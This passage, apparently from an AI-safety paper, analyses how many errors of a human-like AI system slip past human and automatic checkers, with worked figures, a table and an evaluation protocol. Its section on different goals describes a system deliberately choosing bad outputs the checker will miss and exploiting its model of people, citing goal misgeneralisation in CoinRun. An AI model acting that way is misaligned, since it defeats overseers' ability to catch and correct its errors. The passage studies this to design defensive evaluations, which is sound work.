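The number of errors that reach the user depends on how many the system makes and what share the checker misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and an independent checker misses 20% of them, so 20 errors reach the user. If alignment training halves the errors to 50 but the checker now misses 60%, 30 reach the user, even though the system is more accurate. To keep that number to 20, the checker could miss at most 40% of the 50 errors. With a 60% miss rate, the system could make at most 33 errors.

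A low κ would not rule this out. If the checker would get 20% of all 1,000 cases wrong and would share 60% of the system's 50 errors, κ would be only 0.17, lower than most of the figures for current models on silhouettes. This is because κ is limited when accuracies differ. Here it couldn't exceed 0.35 even if the checker shared all 50 errors. Wolff and colleagues describe the same limit for their benchmark, where the highest possible κ approaches zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. For a very accurate system, the share of errors the checker misses is therefore much more informative than κ.

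The balance changes with how the checking is done:

| Who checks | Errors that pass without alignment | Errors that pass with alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person checks all 1,000 outputs | 20 | 30 |
| A person checks only 200 outputs | 84 | 34 |
| An automatic test checks all outputs and misses 20% either way | 20 | 10 |

The second row assumes that the unaligned system's errors are scattered at random. A person who checks 200 outputs will then see 20 errors and catch 16. The aligned system makes 80% of its errors on the 200 cases that people find hardest, so the person checks those, which contain 40 errors, and catches 16. Even if alignment had left the total number of errors at 100, only 68 would go uncaught, compared with 84 for the unaligned system. Predictability is therefore most valuable when people can't check everything, as is usual with a system that produces a lot of output.

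The third row shows the value of a check that doesn't depend on human judgment, such as running the code that a system wrote. With such a check, resemblance to people has no downside, so any reduction in errors is an improvement.

Human-like failures are most helpful to overseers where people know their own limits. People know that a blurred picture is hard to judge, for example, so they can look again or ask for a sharper one. The failures are most misleading where people are confidently wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length seem easy to compare, but people see one as longer. If the system shares that mistake, an overseer won't select the case for checking and won't notice the error if they do check it.

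### When the failure is a different goal

The table covers only accidental errors. A system pursuing its own goal might choose bad outputs that the checker will miss. If it chose all 50 of its bad outputs that way, all 50 would pass, however good the checker was on average. Human-like representations could make this easier, because they help a system predict what people will notice. The human simulator in Christiano and colleagues' vault example is an extreme case.

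An agent can have an unintended goal without deceiving anyone. Someone watching the CoinRun agent on ordinary levels would naturally have assumed that it was trying to reach the coin, and would have found nothing wrong by checking those levels one by one. People would probably be even more likely to make this mistake with a more human-like agent.

Mineault and colleagues' argument that people have experience with human-like minds is partly persuasive here. People know what greed and excuses look like, and might recognize them in a machine sooner than an alien motive. But that experience comes from dealing with people, who have the full combination of human motives and abilities, and a network trained to match human similarity judgments has copied only a small part of that combination. For this kind of failure, tests that distinguish between the possible goals are much more useful than careful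 checking of ordinary outputs.

### What an evaluator should measure

An evaluator should compare the aligned system with a control trained without the human signal, using the people who will actually do the checking.

1. **Shared errors.** Ask the checkers to solve cases with known answers before they see the system's output. Report κ with a confidence interval, along with both accuracies and the share of the system's errors on which the checker gives the same wrong answer. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials, on material where accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%.
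2. **Missed errors.** Show the checkers the system's real outputs, under normal time pressure, and count the errors they accept. Do this separately for cases they call easy and cases they call hard. Count the correct outputs they reject too, since a checker who rejects everything misses nothing.
3. **Predictability.** Ask people to predict whether the system will be right on new cases, including kinds of task they haven't seen it do. Compare their predictions with its actual accuracy to find out where they trust it too much.
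4. **Errors that pass.** Run the whole procedure, with the same limits on checking and the same automatic tests as in real use. Count the errors that remain, giving more weight to the harmful ones.
5. **Errors chosen to pass.** Reward a copy of the system, in a closed test, for getting wrong outputs past the checkers, and do the same with the control. If the aligned copy succeeds more often, its knowledge of people has become a risk.
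6. **Goals.** Give both systems a test like the relocated coin.

All of these measurements need repeating after each major update, because a new version can be just as accurate and fail in different places.
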